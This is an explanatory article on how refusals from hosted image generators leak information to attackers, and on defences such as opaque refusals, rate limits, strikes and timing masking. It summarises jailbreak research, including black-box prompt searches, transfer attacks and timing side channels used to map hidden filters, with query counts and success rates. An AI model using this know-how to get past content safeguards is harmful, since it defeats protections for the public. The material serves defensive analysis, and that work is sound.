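# Limiting attacker feedback in hosted image generators: opaque refusals, rate limits, strikes and bans

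## What does a hosted image generator tell a user when it refuses?

A hosted image generator is an online service that turns a written request into a picture on its provider's computers. ChatGPT includes one, and developers can build the same image models into their own apps through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Users never have a copy of the model, so the provider can check every request and every finished picture and withhold whatever breaks its rules.

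It also means that outsiders learn about those checks mainly from the service's answers. A *query* is one request together with its answer. *Feedback* is everything the answer reveals: the verdict, its wording, its timing and any image. Someone who wants a forbidden picture can use feedback to work out which requests get through, and a program can do this much faster than a person. Companies can make their answers less informative, or limit and penalise requests, but both measures also affect ordinary users.

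### The path of one request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, is a fair guide to how such a service works, though it covers the release before the current one, Images 2.6. It describes three checks. The first is a prompt filter, a language model that compares the request with OpenAI's policy before it reaches the image system. If the two conflict, the service refuses at once. Inside the image system, a second model examines the text again, along with any picture the user has uploaded, and can stop the job before drawing starts. The image model then makes the picture, and the second model acts as an output checker, inspecting the result before the user sees it.

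Many services add a rewriting step, in which a language model expands a short request into a fuller description. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied this step in DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model. The rewriting model can refuse a request on its own. Language models also answer with some randomness, so the same request may pass on one try and fail on the next. Microsoft's Azure service rewrites the request first and then applies its filters to the result, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*.

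Prompt filters and output checkers catch different things. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of both layers on the same 3,112 images, which the company generated from prompts written to provoke violations. An automated grader marked 685 of the images as violations. The prompt layer caught 529 of those, the image layer caught 598, and together they caught 658. Run in order, the prompt filter would stop 529 before an image was generated, the output checker would stop another 129 afterward, and 27 would get past both.

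Image generators often answer a forbidden request with a harmless picture instead of a refusal. When OpenAI tested the main Images 2.5 model on deliberately hard prompts, 77.0% produced a harmless picture, 21.9% were blocked and 1.09% produced a violating picture that the filters missed. For sexual content, 89.1% were blocked and 10.4% produced a harmless picture. Whether a user mostly sees refusals or harmless pictures therefore depends on the kind of content they request. Training may partly explain the harmless pictures. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to turn violating requests into safe ones, and the share of violating pictures was 6.7%, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode.

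### What an answer can reveal

The least a service can reveal is the verdict, blocked or allowed. Researchers call this hard-label feedback. Most services add something to it.

The detail most often added to a refusal is the rule that triggered it. Developers using OpenAI's earlier gpt-image-1 model received a message that the safety system had rejected the request, with no reason given. One developer quoted it in the forum thread *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)* after the system blocked a meme about Yoda. Newer errors are more specific. A gpt-image-2 refusal that a developer copied into the thread *API Issue* gave the category as "sexual" and the stage as "output".

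OpenAI documents the format in *Image generation*, its guide for developers, which lists three possible stages (input, output and unknown) and coarse categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. OpenAI withholds its internal labels and scores. It also advises developers to keep the message to end users generic and to save the details for logs, support and light hints. But the guide's sample code turns a harassment block into advice on what to remove. A generic message in an app also doesn't hide the details from an attacker who is a developer and reads the error directly, though OpenAI may ask organisations to verify themselves before they use the image models.

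Other companies tell the user more. Microsoft returns the category and a severity level, which can show whether a change to the request brought it closer to acceptable. A category alone cannot show this. The most informative refusals give a full explanation. In *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*, a March 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, Caio_P posted a refusal in which an experimental Gemini model declined to draw a kettle because someone could fill it with boiling water and scald a person.

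A refusal that names the stage at which a request was blocked helps an attacker even if it doesn't name the rule. An "input" block points to the prompt's wording or an uploaded picture, while an "output" block shows that the request passed the earlier checks and the finished picture was the problem.

A service that hides the stage at which it refused a request may still reveal it through delay. An early refusal can come back in moments, while a late one has to wait for the picture, which OpenAI warns developers can take up to two minutes for complex prompts. Villa and colleagues used this side channel, or unintended source of information, to map the hidden filters in DALL·E. Billing may also reveal the stage. In a forum thread about faulty edits, titled *Image Generation*, a developer reported that early refusals seemed to be free while late ones appeared on the bill, and that in ChatGPT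 the picture visibly started and then aborted. That is one user's account, but anything that happens only after drawing begins shows that drawing began, including the partial images that developers can ask to receive while a picture is in progress.

Rewriting a prompt also gives the user feedback. OpenAI's *Images*, a reference page for the API, lists a field that returns the revised prompt with the finished image, showing the user what the language model added or softened. Users in the thread *Worried about being banned*, from the DALL·E 3 period, pointed out that an error comes with no revised prompt.

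The image may be the most informative part of any response, because it shows whether a request that got through also produced what the attacker wanted.

### Searching with nothing but the answers

A service might ban only pictures of dogs and tell users only whether each request was "blocked" or "allowed". A user who asks for a dog is blocked, while a request for a teapot is allowed but produces a teapot. To get the banned picture, the user needs a request that the filters allow and that still produces a dog. A program can look for one by varying its requests and using each answer to choose the next variation. This is called *black-box search* because the program uses only the service's answers and has no access to the model's internals.

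The information in a refusal affects how easily an attacker can find a prompt that gets through. If each refusal included a score for how dog-like the request was, a drop from 0.97 to 0.91 would show that the last change had helped, even though the service blocked both requests. The attacker could use the scores to guide further changes. If the service reported only that it had blocked each request, the attacker couldn't tell the two refusals apart.

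A response that shows only whether a query was blocked carries at most one bit of information. If a refusal also names one of two stages and one of four rules, there are nine possible responses, and the maximum rises to $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. When the filter blocks 99 in 100 queries, the bare verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the attacker could have guessed it, while the stage and rule can still vary between refusals. An explanation is therefore most useful to attackers when nearly all their queries are blocked. The main problem with hiding it is that honest users also need it most when their queries keep getting blocked.

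*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) also uses dogs as a test case. In one task, a program had to get a photo of a dog past a dog detector by altering the photo's pixels. Someone using an image generator usually chooses words instead, and the service produces the image. Results from this line of research therefore apply only loosely to image generators, though its vocabulary fits them well.

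### Flagged queries and false positives

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query *flagged* if the filter labels it as bad, whatever it really contains. In their example, a photo of a puppy is flagged if a filter for indecent images blocks it. That query is also a *false positive*, meaning a permitted request or image that the filters flag by mistake. The attacker wants the opposite error, in which the filter lets a forbidden picture through.

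The term is useful because flagged queries can cost an attacker far more than others. Debenedetti and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $c_0$ the base cost of each, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number of flagged queries and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of each of those. A service that logs its users can make $c_{\text{flagged}}$ large by slowing, suspending or banning the account behind the queries.

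Without such penalties, a flagged query may cost an attacker less than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues had social media uploads in mind, where an ordinary query costs almost nothing, but OpenAI lists a square GPT Image 2 picture at between $0.006 and $0.211, depending on quality. Early refusals are free, if the developer who complained about billing is right.

Penalties on flagged queries push attackers towards longer searches that trip the filter less often. In an invented example, each query costs $0.006 and each flag costs the attacker $1 in lost accounts. A search of 1,000 queries with 600 flagged then costs $606, of which only $6 is for the queries. A more careful search might use 5,000 queries with only 200 flagged, for a total of $230. Debenedetti and colleagues built programs that make this trade, using more queries in order to have fewer flagged.

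Penalties also require the service to know who is asking. That is harder when requests come through another company's app, where thousands of people may share one developer account. In the December 2026 version of *Image generation*, OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers attach a stable, disguised identifier for each end user. The Images 2.5 card mentions suspending accounts only for biological misuse, in some cases where OpenAI detects ongoing patterns of it.

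Any penalty for flagged queries will sometimes punish users whose queries were wrongly flagged. Users in *Worried about being banned* described repeated policy warnings for a cross-stitch giraffe and for a floating cat. The user who wanted the cat sometimes spent $1,000 a day on the service and saw a risk of suspension. These anecdotes don't show how often false positives occur, but OpenAI (2025) published a rate in its safety card for GPT-4o image generation, using test conversations derived from outside testers' attempts to break the filters. With prompt and output blocking alone, the system avoided refusing permitted requests 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, that fell to 85.6%, while the score for avoiding forbidden output rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%.

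Those test conversations came from people probing the limits, so the error rate for everyday requests is probably much lower. Neither the April nor the September 2026 card has a comparable figure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users make 4 billion images a week, so even one wrongful block for every thousand images would mean four million a week.

### Less information or fewer queries

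A service that wants to hinder black-box search has several measures to choose from:

- an opaque refusal, which does not say which rule, word, image feature or filter caused it;
- a blurred or replaced image, which hides what the model drew (returning a harmless picture without saying so is called silent substitution);
- a rate limit, which caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time;
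- strikes and bans, where each recorded violation counts toward a penalty and enough of them can close the account;
- stateful detection, which judges a query in the light of earlier ones, from one account or from many.

Opaque refusals and altered images reduce how much an attacker learns from each query, while rate limits, bans and stateful detection reduce how many queries the attacker can make. Strikes also reduce the number of queries, but only flagged queries count toward them.

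*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between limiting how many queries an attacker can make and limiting what each answer reveals. It studies attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In its "query-limited" setting, the attacker sees full scores but can make only a limited number of queries. Price alone can set that limit. One commercial filter cited in the paper charged $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, or about $2,400 for a million. In the "label-only" setting, the attacker sees no scores.

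Attackers can partly make up for missing information with extra queries. Ilyas and colleagues showed that a program without access to scores can estimate a substitute for them, but it needed a median of 2.7 million queries per attack, compared with 11,550 with scores. An opaque refusal may therefore only slow down a determined attacker on a service with no query cap. It can do much more on a service with a cap, because the attacker has a limited number of queries to make up for the missing information. A cap is weaker than it looks if the service explains every refusal, because the attacker then learns more from each query.

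Neither approach offers much protection against a *transfer attack*, which someone prepares on another system and then tries on the target with few or no queries. Ilyas and colleagues note that such attacks do not always work on the target, and an attacker whose prepared request fails has to go back to learning from refusals.

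## How much does an attacker's search depend on feedback?

An attacker learns from an answer only what they could not have predicted. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. If $p$ is the chance that the service blocks a query, a bare blocked-or-allowed answer carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

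bits.

If the service blocks half of the attacker's queries, $p$ is 0.5, each term is 0.5, and the answer carries one bit. If it blocks one query in twenty, $p$ is 0.05, the terms are about 0.22 and 0.07, and the answer carries about 0.29 bits. The answer also carries about 0.29 bits if the service blocks nineteen queries in twenty.

A refusal that names a reason raises the limit. With $k$ equally likely reasons, the limit becomes $H(p) + p \log_2 k$. The extra term includes $p$ because the reason arrives only with a block. With four possible reasons, the limits in bits are:

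| Share of queries blocked | Verdict only | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 2.19 |

An attacker who nearly always fails could therefore learn over seven times as much from refusals that give a reason. The real gain is often smaller, because attackers can guess many of the reasons. Someone who asks for a nude and gets back the category "sexual" learns little more than that the request was refused. The stage at which the service stopped the request is harder to guess, so it may be more useful to an attacker than the category.

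The same arithmetic sets a minimum length for some searches. Picking out one item from a million takes about 20 bits, so it needs at least 20 queries at 1 bit each, or 70 at 0.29 bits. Real searches take longer because nobody knows how to choose queries that divide the possibilities so neatly.

The formula also gives the amount of information an attacker gains per block. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that one common kind of test in these searches yields two bits per flagged query, which matches the formula when the filter blocks half of all queries. If the filter blocked only one in twenty, the attacker would learn about 5.7 bits per block, which is better for an attacker limited mainly by the number of blocks.

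### Hiding the scores of image classifiers

Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of how much feedback helps an attacker, because researchers can hide the scores and count how many more queries an attack then needs. Ilyas and colleagues did this with the InceptionV3 classifier. Their attack had to alter a photo slightly so that the classifier gave it a specific wrong label, chosen at random.

Most of the rise from 11,550 queries to 2.7 million came from hiding the top label's score. When the attack could see only that score, it needed a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when it could see all the scores. Hiding that score too multiplied the number of queries by another 54. The success rate fell only from 99.2% to 93.6% and then to 90%. At the price Ilyas and colleagues cited for a commercial filter, the cost of the attack would rise from about $22 to nearly $6,500.

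Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service, even though it returned scores for only some labels and did not publish a full list of its labels.

Attacks that use only labels now need far fewer queries than they once did. The Boundary Attack, an early example, originally needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. In the comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, the later attacks HopSkipJump and RayS needed medians of 1,752 and 328 queries, respectively.

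Those numbers overstate the fall in queries. The comparison used an easier target than the original experiment, and on that target the Boundary Attack needed only 4,555 queries, 2.6 times as many as HopSkipJump's 1,752. That HopSkipJump figure applied to a limit on the total change across the photo, while RayS had a limit on the change to any single pixel value. Under RayS's limit, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries, about eleven times as many as RayS.

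The figure of 328 also isn't comparable with the 2.7 million that Ilyas and colleagues measured, because their attack had to produce one particular wrong label, while any wrong label counted in the later comparison. Getting past a filter is closer to the easier task, since the attacker only needs the filter to stop labeling the picture as forbidden.

Even with those corrections, the attacks improved while still receiving only a verdict for each query. The newer programs chose more informative queries. About half of HopSkipJump's were flagged, so each verdict gave the attacker close to a full bit of information. Withholding scores greatly increased the number of queries an attacker needed, but better attacks reversed part of that increase, and a service that already withholds scores can't repeat the measure to restore it.

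Bare verdicts have also been enough to defeat much stronger defences than these classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reported that an automated search defeated text safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI with one bit of feedback per query. The search took hundreds of thousands of queries, on accounts exempt from bans.

### From pixels to prompts

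These query counts are only a loose guide to image generators, because the attacker can't make a tiny change to the picture the output checker judges and see its effect. The image model makes that picture, and changing one word in the prompt can alter all of it. The same prompt can also produce a picture that the checker blocks on one try and a different picture that it allows on the next.

The filter on uploaded pictures is a partial exception. The attacker controls every pixel of an upload, so the classifier results may apply better to this filter. But even after an upload is accepted, the generator still has to make the forbidden picture and the output checker has to miss it.

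Working through prompts also helps the attacker, because a person or a language model can suggest complete rewordings that already have a fair chance of success. A program that alters pixels has to build up its result from many small changes. This difference is probably the main reason searches on image generators take tens of queries rather than thousands.

A prompt that gets past the filters must also produce an unsafe picture. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried prompts from an older attack called MMA-Diffusion on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Every prompt produced a picture. With one picture per prompt, however, one automated detector rated none of the pictures unsafe, and another rated 13.33% unsafe. An attacker who could see only whether the filters allowed each prompt would have counted them all as successes.

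But a service can't simply hide the returned picture, because it is what the customers came for.

### Query counts on image generators

Researchers often compare new attacks with SneakyPrompt, a 2024 program that repeatedly rewrites a blocked prompt. Three studies from the second half of 2026 made this comparison, and each introduced its own program. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, measured the queries their program, CRACK, used on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old downloadable model, with extra filters added. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, counted the queries their program, MIND, used on SDXL, a newer downloadable model. Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TYPO*, attacked commercial services, including GPT-Image-2.

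| Program | Target | Feedback from the target | Average queries | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Verdict and picture | Up to 39.96 | 47–92% | Wen and colleagues |
| JailFuzzer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Success or failure | 29.55 | 43–85% | Wen and colleagues |
| CRACK | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Verdict and picture | 6 | 83–99% | Wen and colleagues |
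| MIND | SDXL | Type of refusal and picture | 14.33 | 97.89% | Yang and colleagues |
| SneakyPrompt | GPT-Image-2 | Verdict and picture | 31.94 rounds | 13% | Xie and colleagues |
| TYPO | GPT-Image-2 | Verdict and picture | 2.61 | 95% | Xie and colleagues |

The ranges for Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how much success depended on the filter when the test prompts stayed the same. Comparisons between targets are risky because the studies used different filters, forbidden content and standards of success. SneakyPrompt's success rate dropped to 13% on GPT-Image-2, which shows how much the target and the task can matter. The figure of 31.94 rounds appears to cover only the successful searches. If so, it leaves out the effort spent on the other 87%.

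CRACK's figure of six may not measure quite the same thing as the other figures. Wen and colleagues define a query as a request to the image model, but they explain the total as three rounds, with the attacker's own language models making two evaluations in each.

Another test by Wen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long an unguided search would take. They made 10,000 random rewordings of forbidden prompts and counted how many got past the filters and still produced a picture close to the request. With a text filter alone, 12.3% did. Adding an image filter cut this to 2.7%, and adding a third filter, which compared the text with the picture, cut it to 0.4%. Someone trying rewordings at random would need on average about 8 attempts with one filter, 37 with two and 250 with all three. Guided searches take fewer than 250 attempts, but the added filters made the unguided search about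 thirty times as long without hiding anything from the attacker.

TYPO's average of 2.61 queries per harmful request is the most troubling figure for a hosted service, since no practical rate limit would stop a search that short. Xie and colleagues paid less than $0.04 for each harmful request they tried. They sought images containing readable harmful text, such as instructions on a poster, while most earlier attacks aimed at forbidden scenes. When they sent the same requests to GPT-Image-2 unchanged, none succeeded.

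Feedback explains only part of that result. Without any repeated search, TYPO still succeeded on 62% of requests. A version that picked its next attempts at random, using the answers mainly to know when to stop, reached 89% in an average of 7.34 rounds. The full program, which used earlier answers to choose its next attempts, reached 95% in 3.12 rounds. Learning from the answers shortened the search by about four rounds and raised the success rate by six percentage points.

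TYPO also got some of its feedback without querying OpenAI's model. It ran each prompt through a filter on the attacker's own computer and rewrote or discarded any that the filter rejected. This cut the average number of queries to GPT-Image-2 from 3.48 to 2.61 and raised the success rate from 93% to 95%. A hosted service cannot observe or limit these local checks.

Opaque refusals would have made almost no difference to TYPO, because it scored every refusal as zero, whatever the reason. Its search relied on the pictures that got through, which another AI model scored for how harmful and usable their text was.

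The low count may reflect a gap in the filters as much as the quality of the search. AutoDAN-Turbo, a program designed to attack chatbots, also reached 83% on GPT-Image-2 in this test, in an average of 14.87 rounds. When Xie and colleagues added a filter that read the words in each finished picture, only 9% of the pictures with plainly presented text got past it, but 81% did with one other style of presentation. OpenAI has since released Images 2.5 and 2.6, which none of the three studies tested.

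### Does it help to know which filter said no?

MIND provides the most direct measurement of how much an attacker gains from more specific feedback. It distinguishes between a written refusal, a blacked-out or blurred picture, and a picture with the forbidden element removed, and uses these differences to keep a running estimate of how the target's defences work.

Yang and colleagues compared the full program with a version that received only yes-or-no signals. With only those signals, the average number of queries rose from 14.33 to 23.4, and the success rate fell from 97.89% to 84.21%. If the averages include failed searches, each success took about 15 queries with the detailed feedback and 28 without it, nearly twice as many. That increase helps the defender, but it is far smaller than the 234-fold difference between full scores and bare labels in the work by Ilyas and colleagues.

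The test does not isolate the value of knowing the type of refusal. The full version also used a large AI model to interpret the returned pictures, while the reduced version used simple detectors, and this must account for some of the difference. The reduced version could also still tell whether a picture was unsafe and whether it matched the request, which is more feedback than a bare verdict. The test was run on SDXL, a model that researchers can run themselves. Yang and colleagues also attacked hosted services, with success rates of up to 91.58% on Alibaba's Wan-2.5 and 70.52% on Google's Gemini-3-pro, but they did not repeat the comparison there.

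Removing the attacker's running estimate of the defences hurt the attack about as much as simplifying the feedback did. The success rate fell to 83.16%, and the average number of queries rose to 24.96. Detailed feedback seems to help mainly when the attacker keeps track of what it implies.

CRACK also uses filter-specific feedback, but gets it from its own stand-in filters, because Wen and colleagues assume that the service reveals only whether a prompt was safe and, if so, the picture. CRACK uses the stand-ins' verdicts to guess which of the target's filters caused a refusal. Opaque refusals don't prevent this, because the attacker only needs a reasonable idea of what kinds of filter the service is likely to have.

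Wen and colleagues tested how much this guesswork contributed, but they reported only success rates, not query counts. Against a filter that looks at the text and the picture together, success fell from 83.01% to 44.15% when they removed the component that diagnoses which filter objected. When they also removed the component that judges progress, success was 60.12%, higher than when they removed the diagnosis alone. Part of the fall to 44.15% therefore probably comes from how the components work together, and the diagnosis may matter less than the fall suggests.

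None of the three studies gave its program a category or severity label like those OpenAI and Microsoft return to developers. The studies show that better feedback can help an attacker, but not how much those labels would help. TYPO's results suggest that they may help very little for some kinds of content.

### Attacks that do not need the target's answers

Limiting feedback does not hinder attacks that get their information elsewhere, such as transfer attacks. Xie and colleagues took the prompts that TYPO had found on each of four commercial models and sent them unchanged to the other three. Between 57% and 83% succeeded. GPT-Image-2 was the most resistant, but 57–68% of the prompts from the other models still worked on it.

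The case for any one company making its refusals opaque is weaker if a competitor explains its refusals or is slower to ban accounts. An attacker can search for working prompts on the competitor's generator and then bring the finished prompts over, so the stricter company sees only the last step.

An attacker can also prepare prompts without querying the target. Li and colleagues did this using only public filters and models on their own computers. With one picture per prompt, 22.22% of their prompts produced an unsafe picture on GPT-Image-2. With four pictures per prompt, the figure was 26.67% when measured by one detector and 40.00% by the other. Across six test systems they assembled from public filters and generators, the averages with four pictures were 29.2% and 33.3%.

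Those rates are well below TYPO's 95%, though the two studies targeted different content. The gap suggests that an attacker who gives up the target's feedback may fail more often. But GPT-Image-2 returned a picture for 93.33% of the prompts, so most of the failures were safe pictures rather than refusals, and a strike system would have had few blocked requests to count.

Keeping the type of filter secret did not help much either. Li and colleagues did not know which type the target used, so they prepared their prompts against two kinds of stand-in filter. Prompts prepared against only one kind, a language model, worked about as well on average across the six test systems. A stronger filter helped more. Their prompts got past the weaker of the two target filters 75.33% of the time and the stronger one 49.33% of the time.

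Other attacks collect feedback once and then reuse it. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe PromptTune, which uses a language model to rewrite forbidden requests. They call it query-free because it can rewrite a new request without consulting the image model. But its two trained versions first need examples of which rewritings succeed, so only the basic version needs no access to the image model at all.

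Jiang and colleagues used 66,000 such examples, each with two rewritings that they had tried on an image model with safeguards, which implies at least 132,000 queries. On a hosted service, that many requests would be easy to notice and would cost about $800 at OpenAI's lowest listed price for a square GPT Image 2 picture. But Jiang and colleagues used SDXL-Turbo, which an attacker can download and run in private, with no account to ban. They also report that attacks that query the target are more efficient with the trained program, so private preparation can shorten a search on a service that limits queries.

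The simplest way to avoid a search is to copy a prompt that someone else has already found. When people share prompts in online communities, any number of others can use the result of one person's search without needing to learn anything from a refusal. If a search takes 40 queries and 100 people use the result, the search averages 0.4 queries per person.

Shared prompts do not always keep working. Wen and colleagues sent successful prompts to the same model a second time, though they did not study online communities. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with text filters, between 95% and almost 100% of CRACK's prompts worked again, because those filters give the same result for the same words. Results were less predictable with filters that inspect the picture, because the model generates a new picture each time. On DALL·E 3, where the researchers could not see or switch off OpenAI's filters, only 22–25%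 worked again. Someone copying a prompt there would often need several attempts or several prompts, and some of those queries could be flagged.

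## Can refusals be made uninformative?

Website designers dealt with a version of this problem long before image generators existed. If a login page shows "no such user" for an unknown name and "wrong password" for a known one, a stranger can find out who has an account by trying names. Most sites therefore show the same message for both mistakes, such as "incorrect username or password". This makes logging in harder for people who have forgotten which email address they signed up with.

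A login page that shows the same error message for every failed attempt can still reveal which accounts exist. If the server spends time checking the password only when the account exists, it refuses unknown names faster. The usual fix is to do the same amount of work in both cases. Even then, the sign-up page may reveal which accounts exist by rejecting an address that already has one.

### Error messages that broke encryption

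In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that error messages could expose encrypted data. Web browsers at the time sent servers a secret key, encrypted so that only the server could read it. The decrypted message had to follow a fixed format, and some servers returned a distinct error when it did not. An eavesdropper who had recorded the encrypted key could send the server altered copies of it. Each reply revealed only whether that copy had decrypted to the right format, but the attacker knew how each copy differed from the original and could work out the key from about a million replies.

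Serge Vaudenay, another cryptographer, described a much faster attack of this sort in 2002. It worked on a common way of encrypting messages in blocks, in which extra bytes called padding fill the last block. If a server reported bad padding, an attacker could recover a message one byte at a time, with an average of 128 attempts per byte, or about 1,000 for a block of eight bytes. In 2003 Vaudenay and three colleagues could not tell the error messages apart, but they recovered an email password by timing the replies.

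The 1999 standard for encrypted web connections included a remedy for Bleichenbacher's attack. When a server receives a badly formatted key, it substitutes a random one and carries on, so the connection fails later, as it would with any other wrong key. This doesn't affect honest users, because their browsers send keys in the right format. An image generator can't fully copy the remedy, because honest users sometimes trigger its filters by mistake and anyone whose request passes has to get a picture.

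### What services return

OpenAI's refusals have become more informative. In the mid-2025 forum thread *DALL-E API*, a developer quoted a DALL·E refusal in which the message and error code fields were empty. The gpt-image-1 refusal in *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop Culture References)* had a general safety message, and gpt-image-2 refusals added a stage and a category. OpenAI documents the stage and category fields in its guide to GPT-Image-2.5 and kept them in the sample code of a later version of the guide, which covers GPT-Image-2.6. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, those models came out on September 8 and November 4, 2026.

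Anyone can look up what some of Google's refusal codes mean, so these refusals are less secretive than they seem. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asked for a close-up of a determined man in a suit and received an eight-digit support code. For its Gemini image models, Google Cloud publishes a table that links such codes to a category of harm and shows whether the filter blocked the prompt or the image. *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, which covers the Imagen models, lists these codes as on by default.

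Microsoft documents a category and a severity level for its Azure filters, but developers have reported much vaguer errors. In April 2026, a Microsoft moderator answering Mahendra (2026) described a gpt-image-1 request simply as blocked by the safety system. A volunteer who answered Singh (2025), in *DALL·E (gpt-image-1) Prompt Rejected by Content Safety Filter*, and was not speaking for Microsoft, believed that the wording of the error revealed the stage at which a request was blocked, with one message for a blocked prompt and a different one otherwise.

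Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, returns "Request Moderated" when it blocks a prompt or an uploaded picture, and "Content Moderated" when it blocks the finished image.

| Service | Date of the evidence | What a developer receives on a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 and 3 | Mid-2025 | Error type, with no message or code |
| OpenAI, gpt-image-1 | 2025 | General safety message |
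| OpenAI, GPT-Image-2.5 and 2.6 | Late 2026 | Stage and broad category |
| Google, Imagen 3 | Undated | Numeric code, or sometimes nothing |
| Google, Gemini image models | Undated | General reason, sometimes with a code for category and stage |
| Microsoft Azure | July 2025 and April 2026 | General safety message in forum reports; Microsoft documents category and severity |
| Black Forest Labs | Undated | Stage |

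Black Forest Labs' refusals are among the shortest covered here, but they reveal which moderation stage blocked the request. This is harder for an attacker to guess than the category of prohibited content.

None of these refusals includes a score like those that made image classifiers so easy to attack, but attackers can get scores in other ways. Google has an option that returns rounded scores for content that passes its Imagen filters. Black Forest Labs lets developers set the strictness of its filters from 0 to 6, so the strictest setting that a request passes is a rough score. The number of pictures returned can also be informative. A developer noted in *API Issue* that OpenAI sometimes returns fewer pictures than requested without explaining why. If a request for six pictures produces four, the prompt probably passes about two-thirds of the time.

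OpenAI also offers a free moderation service, separate from its image generator, that scores any text or picture. Villa and colleagues tested whether DALL·E 3 used this service as its filter. It apparently didn't, because it accepted 19 of the 363 prompts that the service flagged. But it refused the other 95%, compared with 43% of the prompts that the service passed, so a score from a different filter can still help an attacker guess what the generator's own filter will do.

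### Timing DALL·E's filters

Villa and colleagues studied how much a user could learn about OpenAI's undocumented filters for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI notified developers on November 14, 2025 that it would retire both models, and removed them from the API on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. DALL·E was due to leave ChatGPT on August 30, 2026, according to Notebookcheck. The exact timings therefore describe retired systems, but the method could work on any service that checks requests in stages.

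The simplest experiment tested DALL·E 2 with 25 words and names that it always refused, and with misspelled versions of them. DALL·E 2 refused every original within 0.25 seconds. It also refused the misspelled versions, but its response times were longer and more varied. This suggests that a list of banned words caught the originals and a slower filter caught the misspellings.

The researchers tested DALL·E 3 with 42 adversarial prompts in 27 languages, with three different introductions for each. Most refusals arrived within five seconds. A small cluster came at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most successful pictures, so the researchers inferred that an output checker had rejected finished pictures. The fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The longer delay fits a system that rewrites the prompt before checking it, although a slower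 early filter would also explain it.

ChatGPT was easier for the researchers to observe because OpenAI was sending users' browsers more than it meant to show. While the chat model rewrote a prompt, the new text and internal messages streamed to the browser, though the page never displayed them. The researchers could therefore time the rewriting and the drawing separately. In 362 runs with harmless prompts, a cut-off of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages with an F1 score of 0.99, misplacing only five points. F1 measures accuracy, counting both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

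The researchers then collected 40 errors from ChatGPT, each with one of three messages about the content policy, an "issue" with DALL·E, or the rate limit. Every "issue" error came after the 4.8-second cut-off, while the other two kinds came early. Villa and colleagues concluded that the "issue" message probably meant that an output checker had rejected the finished picture.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI was presenting some refusals as technical faults, and the timing of the errors revealed this. But real faults in the drawing stage would also produce late errors. The researchers had no inside information to check their explanation against, and 40 errors is a small sample.

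The F1 score of 0.99 measures how well the cut-off separated rewriting from drawing in ordinary requests, not how often an attacker could identify the filter behind a refusal. For the API, the researchers could time only the whole reply, and the only evidence was a small bump in the refusals.

The study also didn't measure how many queries an attacker would save by using timing. Villa and colleagues suggest a program could treat a slower refusal as progress, since the request must have passed more filters. They didn't build such a program, and the two ways they found around DALL·E 3's safeguards didn't depend on timing. They reported the ChatGPT leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it in October 2024.

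### Refusals that take as long as pictures

Adding a random delay to every refusal does not reliably hide which filter blocked a prompt, because the early filter's fastest answers are still faster than anything the late filter can produce. Suppose an early refusal takes 0.25 seconds, a late one takes 12.5 seconds, and the service adds a random delay of up to 20 seconds. Any refusal that arrives in less than 12.5 seconds must have come from the early filter. About 61% of early refusals arrive that quickly, so an attacker who sends such a prompt three times has a 94% chance of learning that the early filter blocked it. The delay also makes the average refusal ten seconds slower.

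Villa and colleagues propose copying the timing of successful requests instead. The service records how long successful requests take and fits a curve to those times. When a filter refuses a request, the service picks a random time from the curve and holds the refusal until that much time has passed since the request arrived. Even if the filter decides early, the user receives the refusal when a picture might have arrived.

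The service can send late refusals immediately, because successful pictures go through the same output checker and take about as long. In the DALL·E 3 data, however, late refusals came slightly after the peak for successful pictures, so the timing would not have matched perfectly.

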